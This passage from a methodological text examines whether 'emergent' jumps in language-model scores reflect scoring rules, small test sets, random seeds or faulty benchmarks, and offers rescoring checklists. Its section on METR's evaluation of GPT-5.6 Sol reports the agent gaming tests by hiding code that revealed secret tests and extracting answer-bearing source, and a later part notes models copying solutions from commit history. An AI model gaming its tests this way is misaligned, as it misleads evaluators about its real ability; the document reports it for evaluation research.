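The derivation assumes that $\ell$, the loss on the answer's tokens, falls smoothly with scale. Scaling laws support this only for the average loss over all training text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the loss on a task may not follow that average. For instance, if the training data contained nothing like the test question, the loss on that question depends on how well the model generalizes, which can change with model size independently of the training loss.

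GPT-3's addition scores show how large the difference can be. Under the formula, $-\ln(\text{exact match}) = L\,\ell$, so dividing one model's $-\ln(\text{exact match})$ by another's gives the ratio of their losses, whatever the length of the answer. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8 percent, which gives 2.53, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80 percent, which gives 0.22. If the formula holds, the loss on sums fell about 11-fold as the parameter count rose 13.5-fold. An average loss that followed a power law with an exponent of 0.05 would have fallen by 12 percent.

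Exact match can therefore explain why the curve bends, but even after that correction, the largest GPT-3 had improved far more at sums than at predicting text in general. The loss on the sums might still have followed a smooth curve. To check, a tester would need that loss for models between the two sizes.

A year before Schaeffer and colleagues published, Wei and colleagues took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and plotted the cross-entropy loss of the correct answers next to the usual scores. They had reasoned in advance that a flat loss among small models would mean those models were not getting better at the task, while a falling loss would mean they were improving in ways the usual scores did not show. The loss fell on all six tasks, including for models up to 27 billion parameters whose scores were close to chance.

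Small models did improve while their scores stayed flat, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But on the three tasks with written answers (modified arithmetic, transcribing from the phonetic alphabet and unscrambling words), the loss curve also had what Wei and colleagues call an "elbow" at the point where the scores jumped. Loss has no built-in threshold, so at least some of the change in pace seems to have happened in the models, which counts against Schaeffer and colleagues. Wei and colleagues also found nothing earlier in the loss curves that would have let them predict where the jump would come.

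They agreed that scoring only the final answer to a multi-step problem might hide gradual progress, but objected that this wouldn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance. Testers can check for such a jump on any multi-step benchmark by scoring the steps separately. The result needs careful interpretation, because a step such as "17 × 6 = 102" is itself a short exact answer of several tokens. If a tester marks the whole step right or wrong, the same compounding can occur within it.

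### When a smoother score only means less overconfidence

On the three classification tasks, Wei and colleagues also plotted the probabilities of the incorrect options. The loss fell steadily with scale on both the correct and the incorrect options. The two losses diverged only at a certain model size, and accuracy rose at that same size.

The loss can fall on both the correct and incorrect options, even though their probabilities add up to 1. The paper's explanation is that small models give more extreme probabilities. Suppose a model taking a two-option test puts 0.99 on one option at random. Half the time the correct option gets 0.99, for a loss of 0.01, and half the time it gets 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. The average loss is 2.3 for both the correct and incorrect options. A model that always gives each option 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on both, which is more than two-thirds lower, even though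 neither model is better than chance at identifying the correct option.

Du and colleagues found the same weakness in the Brier score. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 0.25 has a score of 0.75. Both models are guessing, so Du and colleagues treat 0.75 as the chance level and regard any improvement from a worse score down to 0.75 as irrelevant to the task.

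They applied this to the LaMDA result too. If Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, the chance levels for the four tasks would be 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA did better than those. The smooth curve would then mostly show smaller models becoming less wrong in their confidence while still performing no better than guessing. They guessed that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the scores because otherwise the smallest model's score on one task, which asks for the English equivalents of Swahili proverbs, would have been implausibly good.

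*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes from this exchange that, besides checking whether a scoring rule is continuous, one has to compare its values with a meaningful baseline for the task. That seems right, and it is easy to do. A horizontal line at the chance level would have made the LaMDA plots much harder to misread.

### A threshold that remains under continuous scoring

Du and colleagues looked for jumps that would remain under any scoring rule. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. The points for all three models fell on the same curves, so a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored about the same if their loss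 was the same.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese examination set called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, and the turning point did not move. They propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

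This is the best evidence against a purely scoring-based account, but it supports a narrower claim than "jump" suggests, because the scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The flat stretch at chance and the bend after it remained when the scoring rule changed. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly explain why a curve can be steep, so both results could be correct, for different parts of the same curve.

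The evidence also has gaps. Du and colleagues applied the continuous rules only to the two multiple-choice examinations. They scored the math problems by exact match on the final answer, where compounding errors are most likely to flatten the start of the curve. The threshold of 2.2 holds only for models with their tokenizer and mix of text, because both affect the loss. They found that loss also predicted scores in the LLaMA and Pythia model families, but they could not look for the threshold there because the largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate versions.

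The jump on MMLU probably didn't come from the models learning to answer with a letter. RACE, a reading test, uses a similar multiple-choice format with solved examples, and scores on it rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues think the results differ because MMLU is harder. It requires outside knowledge, while RACE supplies the article that contains the answer.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, doubt that comparing curves can settle the dispute. Like Krakauer and colleagues, they would rather see a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the ability. Researchers have found such mechanisms for only a few of the abilities in the 2022 catalogue, so the curves are still the only evidence for most of them.

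### What happens when errors are not independent

The formula $p^L$ assumes that getting one token right doesn't affect the chance of getting the next one right. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this assumption is false, but defend using it because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

A forgotten carry tends to spoil one digit and leave the rest intact, while a model that has misread the question may get every digit wrong. If a model always gets either the whole answer right or every token wrong, exact match equals $p$, so scoring by exact match adds no bend to the curve. For five tokens with an average $p$ of 0.9, exact match could be anywhere between 0.5, if no answer contains more than one error, and 0.9, if the errors all fall in the same answers. If errors are independent, exact match is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, which is near the bottom of that range.

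Differences between items have a similar effect. If a model gets every token right on half the sums and has a $p$ of 0.4 on the other half, its average $p$ is 0.7. The formula predicts an exact-match score of 17 percent, but the true score would be about 50 percent. Clustered errors therefore weaken the artifact, and $p^L$ will often overstate how much of a jump comes from the scoring rule.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can avoid the assumption. The probability that the model produces the whole correct answer is exactly the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token, each computed with the preceding correct tokens in place. These $L$ probabilities differ between positions and between items, and the error comes from replacing them with a single average. Multiplying them within each item and then averaging over the items gives the expected exact-match score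 when the model samples its answers.

Zhao and colleagues use another continuous substitute, the largest loss on any single token in the answer. Like exact match, it depends on the weakest token, but it has no cutoff. If this loss is below 0.69, the model gives every correct token more than half the probability, so it will get the whole answer right if it always picks the most likely token. Under this score, their addition models that differed only in seed still fell into separate clusters, so exact match alone had not caused the split.

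### When only a complete answer is useful

A common reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that nobody wants a sum with four correct digits out of five. A program that copies each digit of a ten-digit account number correctly with probability 0.9 gets the whole number right 35 percent of the time. At 0.99, it does so 90 percent of the time. Exact match is the right rule for anyone making payments, and the change from 35 to 90 percent is what matters to them.

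*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that the choice of measure depends on utility, meaning how much each further gain is worth. One measure can show the gap between American and Chinese AI growing while a similar one shows it shrinking. On this view, choosing a scoring rule involves judging which abilities matter. Schaeffer and colleagues also concede that the best rule arguably depends on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether people's own judgments have thresholds.

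The reply is correct about usefulness, but it doesn't refute their main argument, which was against the idea that models change suddenly and unpredictably. A payment program can become useful abruptly because its error rate per digit has been falling steadily for years, and someone who tracked that rate could have predicted the change. A developer deciding whether to release a model should report the all-or-nothing score, but also needs the error rate to understand why that score changed.

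### A current case: how to score a model that cheats

Scoring rules matter just as much for the agents that laboratories now test on long programming tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarizes an agent's ability by its 50 percent time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people need for tasks the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

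METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

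| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. On a chart of time horizons by release date, the same runs of the same model would look unremarkable under the usual rule, which gives 11.3 hours, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 according to Transformer. Under the rule that gives the highest value, they would look like the largest jump ever recorded.

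This problem differs from the one Schaeffer and colleagues described, and a continuous score would not solve it. A run in which the model gets the answer through a loophole doesn't show whether it could have done the task without it. If METR counts the run as a failure, it may underestimate a model that might have solved the task legitimately. If METR counts it as a success, it treats finding a loophole as programming ability. Excluding such runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

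METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. If so, two laboratories could use the same tasks and score cheating the same way but get different results because one stated the rules more clearly.

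### A checklist for rescoring a claimed jump

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends that researchers use a continuous score, report results separately by difficulty, try different prompts, and look for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump before they claim emergence. The following procedure is based on these checks and the problems above.

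1. Save every model's full outputs, along with the probabilities of the answer tokens or options where the developer provides them. Rescore those outputs without running the models again, so that only the rule changes.
2. Work out the chance level for every rule and draw it on the plot. For four equally likely options, it is 25 percent for accuracy and 0.75 for the Brier score. Ignore any improvement that happens on the wrong side of that line.
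3. For written answers, plot the number of wrong tokens and the loss on the correct answer beside exact match. Before relying on any partial-credit rule, feed it made-up answers with steadily fewer errors and see whether its score changes steadily too.
4. For multiple-choice questions, plot the probability of the correct option against those of the wrong ones. A falling loss on the correct option means little if the loss on the others is falling just as fast.
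5. Multiply the token probabilities for each item to get the exact-match score they imply. If their logarithms change evenly with scale while exact match jumps, the rule accounts for the steepness. If the loss on the task has its own bend at the same model size, look for a cause in the models or their training.
6. Separate the items by difficulty and answer length, for example by the number of digits. Under the formula, a jump caused by compounding errors should be gentler for short answers and nearly vanish for answers of one token.
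7. Repeat the comparison with a few other prompts, including one without solved examples.
8. For agents, decide how to treat rule-breaking before seeing any results, read the transcripts to find it, and publish the estimate under each treatment.
9. Report the all-or-nothing score as well if that is what users depend on, and say how many tokens or steps have to be right for an answer to count.

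## Checking whether the jump survives more test items and more training runs

A jump that remains under a continuous scoring rule can still be an artifact of small samples. The test may have too few items to detect what the small models can do. The developer may also have trained only one model of each size, and that model's score may be unusually high or low by chance.

### How many items it takes to see a weak ability

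The resolution of a test is the smallest difference in accuracy it can register, which is 1 divided by its number of items. On 100 items, a score moves in steps of one percentage point, so a model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent usually scores zero. If the items are independent, the probability that a model with true accuracy $p$ gets none of $n$ items right is

$$P(\text{zero}) = (1-p)^n$$

For a true accuracy of 0.1 percent, this gives:

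| Items | Resolution (percentage points) | Probability of scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 37 percent |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 14 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 percent |

By the same formula, a model with a true accuracy of $3/n$ scores zero on $n$ items only about 5 percent of the time, so a zero on 100 items is compatible with any accuracy up to about 3 percent. A series of zeros on such a test could hide a hundredfold improvement in true accuracy, from 0.01 to 1 percent.

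On multiple-choice tests, small models score near chance instead of near zero, and noise can hide small gains over chance. With four options per item, the standard error of a guesser's score is 4.3 percentage points on 100 items and 0.43 points on 10,000. A test needs about 7,500 items for a one-point gain over chance to equal two standard errors.

Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems for the two arithmetic tasks they had also rescored, two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Still scoring answers by exact match, they found that all four GPT-3 models were above chance on both tasks. Accuracy rose smoothly with model size, even among models that had seemed unable to do the tasks.

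But while the larger test shows that the small models' accuracy was above zero, and even above chance, it doesn't show that they were adding. The sum of two four-digit numbers can take about 18,000 values, so a blind guesser is rarely right. A model that gets the length and first digit of a four-digit sum right and guesses the other three digits is correct far more often, about once in 1,000 tries, even if it can't carry.

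Repeated attempts at the same item also improve resolution. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model retry each item until it had succeeded once or twice, up to around 100,000 attempts, and divided successes by attempts to get the success rate. One of their tasks was guessing a film from emoji, a standard example of a jump. Across models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, the method detected success rates on the order of 1 in 100,000 that rose steadily with size. Even the largest model succeeded only 0.26 percent of the time, so it would have scored zero on an ordinary 100-item test about three times in four.

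With that many attempts, a model can succeed by luck, so Hu and colleagues had to remove films whose titles are common words, such as "it". Their method also overestimates the success rate when sampling stops at the first success. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000. This bias affects the individual estimates more than the trend. The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where every model soon succeeds by guessing.

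Even at finer resolution, some curves did not follow the expected formula. On five of eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately odd patterns in the prompt, success rose faster than $p^L$ does when the loss follows a power law. Hu and colleagues prove that compounding errors over several reasoning steps would slow the curve relative to that formula, so such errors cannot explain the acceleration. They suggest that a second, better mechanism takes over inside larger models, but call their test of this superficial. The evidence for the acceleration is also weak, because each task had only 20 questions.

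### Too few sizes

Adding test items doesn't show how models of intermediate sizes would perform. If an ability develops over a tenfold increase in size, a family in which each model is twice as large as the last will have about three models on the rising part of the curve. The whole rise could fall within the 26-fold gap in size between the two largest models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Checking this requires training another model, which costs far more than writing another thousand arithmetic problems.

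### When only the seed changes

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order in which it sees the training text. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models that differ only in seed acquire the same abilities. They trained small models from scratch, using 250 seeds at every size for a counting task and 200 for addition.

In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it writes the sum backwards, with hints that mark which digits belong together. The models trained on counts of up to 30 numbers and sums of up to 35 digits, and were tested on counts of 60 numbers and sums of 40 digits. A high score therefore requires a procedure that still works on problems longer than those in training.

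At many sizes, the scores across seeds fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so the choice of seed could determine the shape of the scaling curve. On the counting task, seed 93 produced a sharp jump and seed 205 an almost straight line, with the same data and training settings. Models of different sizes aren't meaningfully related just because they share a seed, so each curve is in effect one random draw per size.

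Two clusters can turn a gradual change into a sudden one. Suppose that failed runs score 0 and successful runs score 90 percent, and that success becomes steadily more likely over six sizes:

| Model size | Chance of success | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 30 percent | 0 | 27 |
| 3 | 45 percent | 0 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 55 percent | 90 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 70 percent | 90 | 63 |
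| 6 | 90 percent | 90 | 81 |

The most common score jumps from 0 to 90 between the third and fourth sizes, even though the chance of success rises by only 10 points there, its smallest increase in the table. A developer who trains one model per size will most often get the most common score at each size, and so will often see a jump. Sometimes the curve will dip instead, because a smaller model succeeded by chance and a larger one did not.

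On addition, the most common score jumped at one model size, while the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. On counting, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider, because the share of successful runs fell and then rose, even though the accuracy of those runs kept improving.

The distribution itself changed abruptly at one point. No run of the smallest addition models succeeded, but highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (attention heads move information between tokens). One-layer counting models were almost perfect at the trained lengths but never succeeded on longer sequences, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues call the size at which successful runs first appear the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs began to succeed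 only at larger sizes, so a tester with one run per size would probably set the threshold too high.

The number of training runs also limits which abilities a study can detect. If 10 percent of runs at a given model size produce an ability, there is a 90 percent chance that a single run will miss it and a 35 percent chance that ten runs will all miss it.

### Eighty copies of one language model

Nobody can afford to train a large language model from scratch 200 times. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU, the four-option examination. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

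| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | MMLU accuracy across the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | most near 0 |
| 10 percent | one cluster near 0, another at 25 percent or more |
| over 20 percent | all around or above 25 percent |

An accuracy near zero, far below chance, means that the model isn't giving valid answers. The split at 10 percent therefore mainly separates copies that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question from those that had not. Some copies in the upper cluster had also recovered knowledge, but a score of 25 percent is not evidence that a copy had done so.

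As in the addition task, the two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. A statistical test for more than one peak gave a p-value below 0.001 for the 10 percent mixture. At 5 percent, the loss also showed separate groups among the failures, which accuracy had not distinguished. The loss on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak, so a developer who tracked only that loss could not have seen that the copies differed.

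An important limit of this experiment is that it reinitialized only part of each copy. Most of the parameters came from a model that could already answer MMLU questions, so the experiment shows how reliably a damaged model relearns a skill, which may differ from how reliably a new model learns it. The comparison between sizes is also uneven. At the 10 percent mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version always scored about chance or better, but it went through its training data five times and the smaller model only twice.

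A grammar experiment avoided the first problem by training 80 small models from scratch for each setting. The models turned statements into questions, and the training examples fit both the correct English rule and a cruder one, "move the first auxiliary verb". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent because they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent, and most scored 100 percent, but a few scored 0.

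### Independent runs of a real language model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers much of what partial reinitialization leaves out, using ten complete training runs of the Pythia language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. At the smaller sizes, only some runs ever learned it.

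The runs also learned it at different times, with larger models learning it earlier on average. The probability of the correct number stayed very small and then jumped between two neighboring saved versions of a model, usually 1,000 training steps apart. Probability has no cutoff, so the scoring rule did not cause this jump. Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one, which recovered most of the improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes among its open questions which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in a model's mechanism. This experiment provides direct evidence of such a change, but only for elementary tasks in models with under a billion parameters.

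If small models learn a skill later and less often, the size at which it seems to emerge depends partly on when the developer stops training. Training the same models for longer might lower that size.

Seeds may matter less in large models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds, and found that larger models grew more alike again late in training while the smallest never did. But the comparison averages over text, so a difference in one ability would barely change the result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a large seed effect in a bigger model, with 35 billion parameters. The model was fine-tuned three times with only the seed changed, and accuracy varied by more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that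 the paper tested.

### Tasks that a shallow model cannot do

Some thresholds should survive any number of items and seeds, because the smaller model has no way to do the task. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, describes one, called the retrieval problem. For "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", the model has to follow a chain of references and give the answer at once. With $D$ steps in the chain, Muşat proves that the model needs at least

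$$\log_3(2D)$$

layers. To reach the end of the chain, the last position in the text must gather every link in between, and the amount it has gathered can at most triple with each layer. Two layers can therefore handle no more than 4 steps, three layers no more than 13, and four layers no more than 40.

The proof assumes a simplified form of attention, in which a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares some information, and then receives everything stored there. Real attention heads have limited capacity, which would raise the number of layers needed, but they can also spread their attention without any match, which the proof assumes they cannot do.

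Muşat also trained 64 small models, eight at each depth from one to eight layers, and the later links in the chain did need more layers. The extra layers helped only when training rewarded the model for every intermediate link. Another 64 models trained on the final answer alone, and none learned even a three-step chain at any depth.

Muşat considers the retrieval problem a very strong counterargument to the view that emergent abilities are a mirage. It is a good argument that real thresholds can exist, but it explains the jumps in the 2022 catalogue poorly. The smallest GPT-3 model had 12 layers, enough by this bound for chains of more than 265,000 steps. A model allowed to write down intermediate values can also split a long chain into short ones. Both the retrieval result and the minimum capacity that Zhao and colleagues found place the hard limit well below the size at which an ability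 usually becomes visible.

### The same shortage at the top of the range

A test with too few hard items can give imprecise estimates for very strong models. METR estimates an agent's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

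The new tasks also moved the estimates themselves. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57 percent, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. Part of the apparent speed of progress therefore depends on the choice of tasks. (METR corrected a separate error in its calculations in March, so these are not its current values.)

The Decoder reports that even in the larger suite, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model with a measurement in that range.

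METR runs each task six times, but six runs of 5 tasks give less information than single runs of 30 different tasks, because the results of repeated runs are often the same. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every one of the longest tasks is also either always passed or always failed, a score on five of them can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. An agent that could do 90 percent of all such tasks would have a 59 percent chance of passing all five, and an agent that could do only half would have a 3 percent chance. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

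According to The Decoder, METR thinks the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from today's best public ones. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks. Even so, it sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

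### What a report of a jump should contain

A sound report gives the number of test items, the chance level, and an uncertainty interval for every score, including the zeros. It lists every model size tested, so readers can see how far apart the sizes on either side of the jump are. It also gives the number of training runs for each size and plots each run as a separate point, because an average of 45 percent could mean that every run scored 45 or that half scored 90 and half scored 0.

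An interval based on test items applies only to the models tested. To learn whether the result would hold in a new training run, the tester needs more seeds, ideally at the sizes just below and just above the jump. If three runs of the smaller model all fail, its chance of success could still be as high as 63 percent. Ten failures lower that limit to 26 percent. Small effects need many more runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 seeds per condition, and one of 3.2 points about 40. When more runs are too expensive, the tester should state that each point is a single run.

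On 2,000 three-digit addition problems, GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model scored 8 percent and its largest model scored 80 percent, with margins of error of about 1 and 2 points respectively. That is more than enough precision to show that the two models differ. But OpenAI published only one model of each size, so it is unknown how often another 13-billion-parameter training run would have done much better.

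## Checking whether a zero score means the ability is absent

Adding test items can show that a model that scored zero actually succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. More items don't help if something other than a lack of ability keeps the model from scoring, such as a wrong answer key or a prompt that leaves no room for the intermediate steps the model needs to write down. A latent ability is one that a model has but that tests have not yet shown. Finding it takes elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can.

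Some methods of elicitation take much more work than others, so it makes sense to start with the easiest checks. For example, first checking whether the test marks correct answers as wrong could avoid a week of unnecessary fine-tuning.

### Faulty test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, changes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. Over six months, the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4 percent of the 138 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person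 to solve.

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. For example, one problem's tests cover three bugs in a mathematics library, but its description covers only one.

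About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, are faulty. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, and the best models were already close to that. The true share of faulty problems could be higher, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the benchmark itself, earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10 percent in *SWE-bench Verified*.

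Some models pass faulty problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning contained information about this parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software, so its success on that problem was evidence of memory more than of programming skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Yet the best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.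 Some tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions through. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied the solution from a project's commit history.

For a small test, someone who knows the subject can read the failed items, write a second correct answer using a different method, and check whether it passes. If correct answers are being rejected and fixing the grading raises the score, the old score was too low, because the model hasn't changed and nobody has elicited anything new from it.

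### The form of the answer

A model may also know the answer but give it in a form that the scoring program cannot use. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 without solved examples. They asked for direct answers in two ways. One prompt ended with a phrase suited to the answer format, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and the other ended simply with "The answer is". They also let the model write out its reasoning first, which the last column shows:

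| Test | Direct answer, phrase suited to the format | Direct answer, "The answer is" | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 12.7 | 54.3 | 54.8 |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8 | 53.8 | 91.4 |
| MultiArith (math word problems) | 17.7 | 22.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (harder math word problems) | 10.4 | 12.5 | 40.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | not reported | 57.6 |

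Scores near 13 percent on the first two tests are far below chance, which suggests a problem with the form of the answers, as with GPT-3's zero on Word in Context. Changing the closing phrase raised both scores by more than 40 points, but only to about chance. The gain shows that the low scores were not evidence of inability, but it is almost no evidence that the model can do the tasks. On StrategyQA, a tester who compared only the first and last columns would attribute a 42-point gain to written reasoning, when nearly all of it came from the closing phrase.

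A less demanding test can reveal abilities that a more demanding one hides. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the idea of task demands from research on children. A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a child may fail a test because they misunderstood the question. In an arithmetic test, turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

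Researchers tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, measuring each of four abilities in a more and a less demanding way. The more demanding grammar test showed the model two sentences and asked it to answer "1" or "2" for the more correct one. The less demanding test checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, which doesn't require it to understand a question. For word prediction, the researchers either asked the model which word was most likely to come next or measured the probability it gave that word. For analogies and trick questions, the model either wrote the answer, which was more demanding, or chose it from a list.

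The less demanding methods generally gave higher scores, and the advantage tended to be larger for small models. Pythia and OLMo models of all sizes scored about at chance when asked about grammar, but comparing probabilities gave better results. Hu and Frank also tested ten versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model saved at different points in training. On analogies and word prediction, the less demanding method showed progress earlier.

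A model that knows nothing scores near zero when it has to write an answer and 50 percent when it chooses between two, so part of the advantage of choosing is just a higher chance level. The word-prediction and grammar results don't have this problem, because the two methods either measure the probability of the same word or have the same chance level. The link between model size and the advantage was clear for word prediction (p = 0.005) but only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the trick questions, and the Pythia models showed little sign of it on most tasks.

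If a model scores higher when a test allows an easier form of answer, it has information that it couldn't express in the original test, but it might not be able to use that information in practice. For example, a model that assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones might still be useless as a grammar checker.

### The wording of the prompt and its examples

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 different openings for the model's answer to MultiArith problems:

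| Opening | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "First," | 77.3 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 13.1 |
| No added text | 17.7 |

None of these phrases contains any arithmetic, so a gain cannot come from information in the prompt. The meaningless phrases are a control. They show that extra text alone doesn't help and that the useful phrases work by getting the model to write out its reasoning.

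Trying many prompts and keeping the best result can inflate a model's score by chance. On a 100-item test with four options per item, a model that only guesses will score 25 percent on average, but the best of 16 independent attempts will score about 33 percent. A tester should therefore choose the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another.

Solved examples give a model more information than an instruction does, so success with them may come from the examples rather than from an ability the model already had. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that most emergent abilities are really in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models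 did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that examples are essential for emergent abilities that involve reasoning, and that fine-tuning on instructions improves scores without producing real reasoning.

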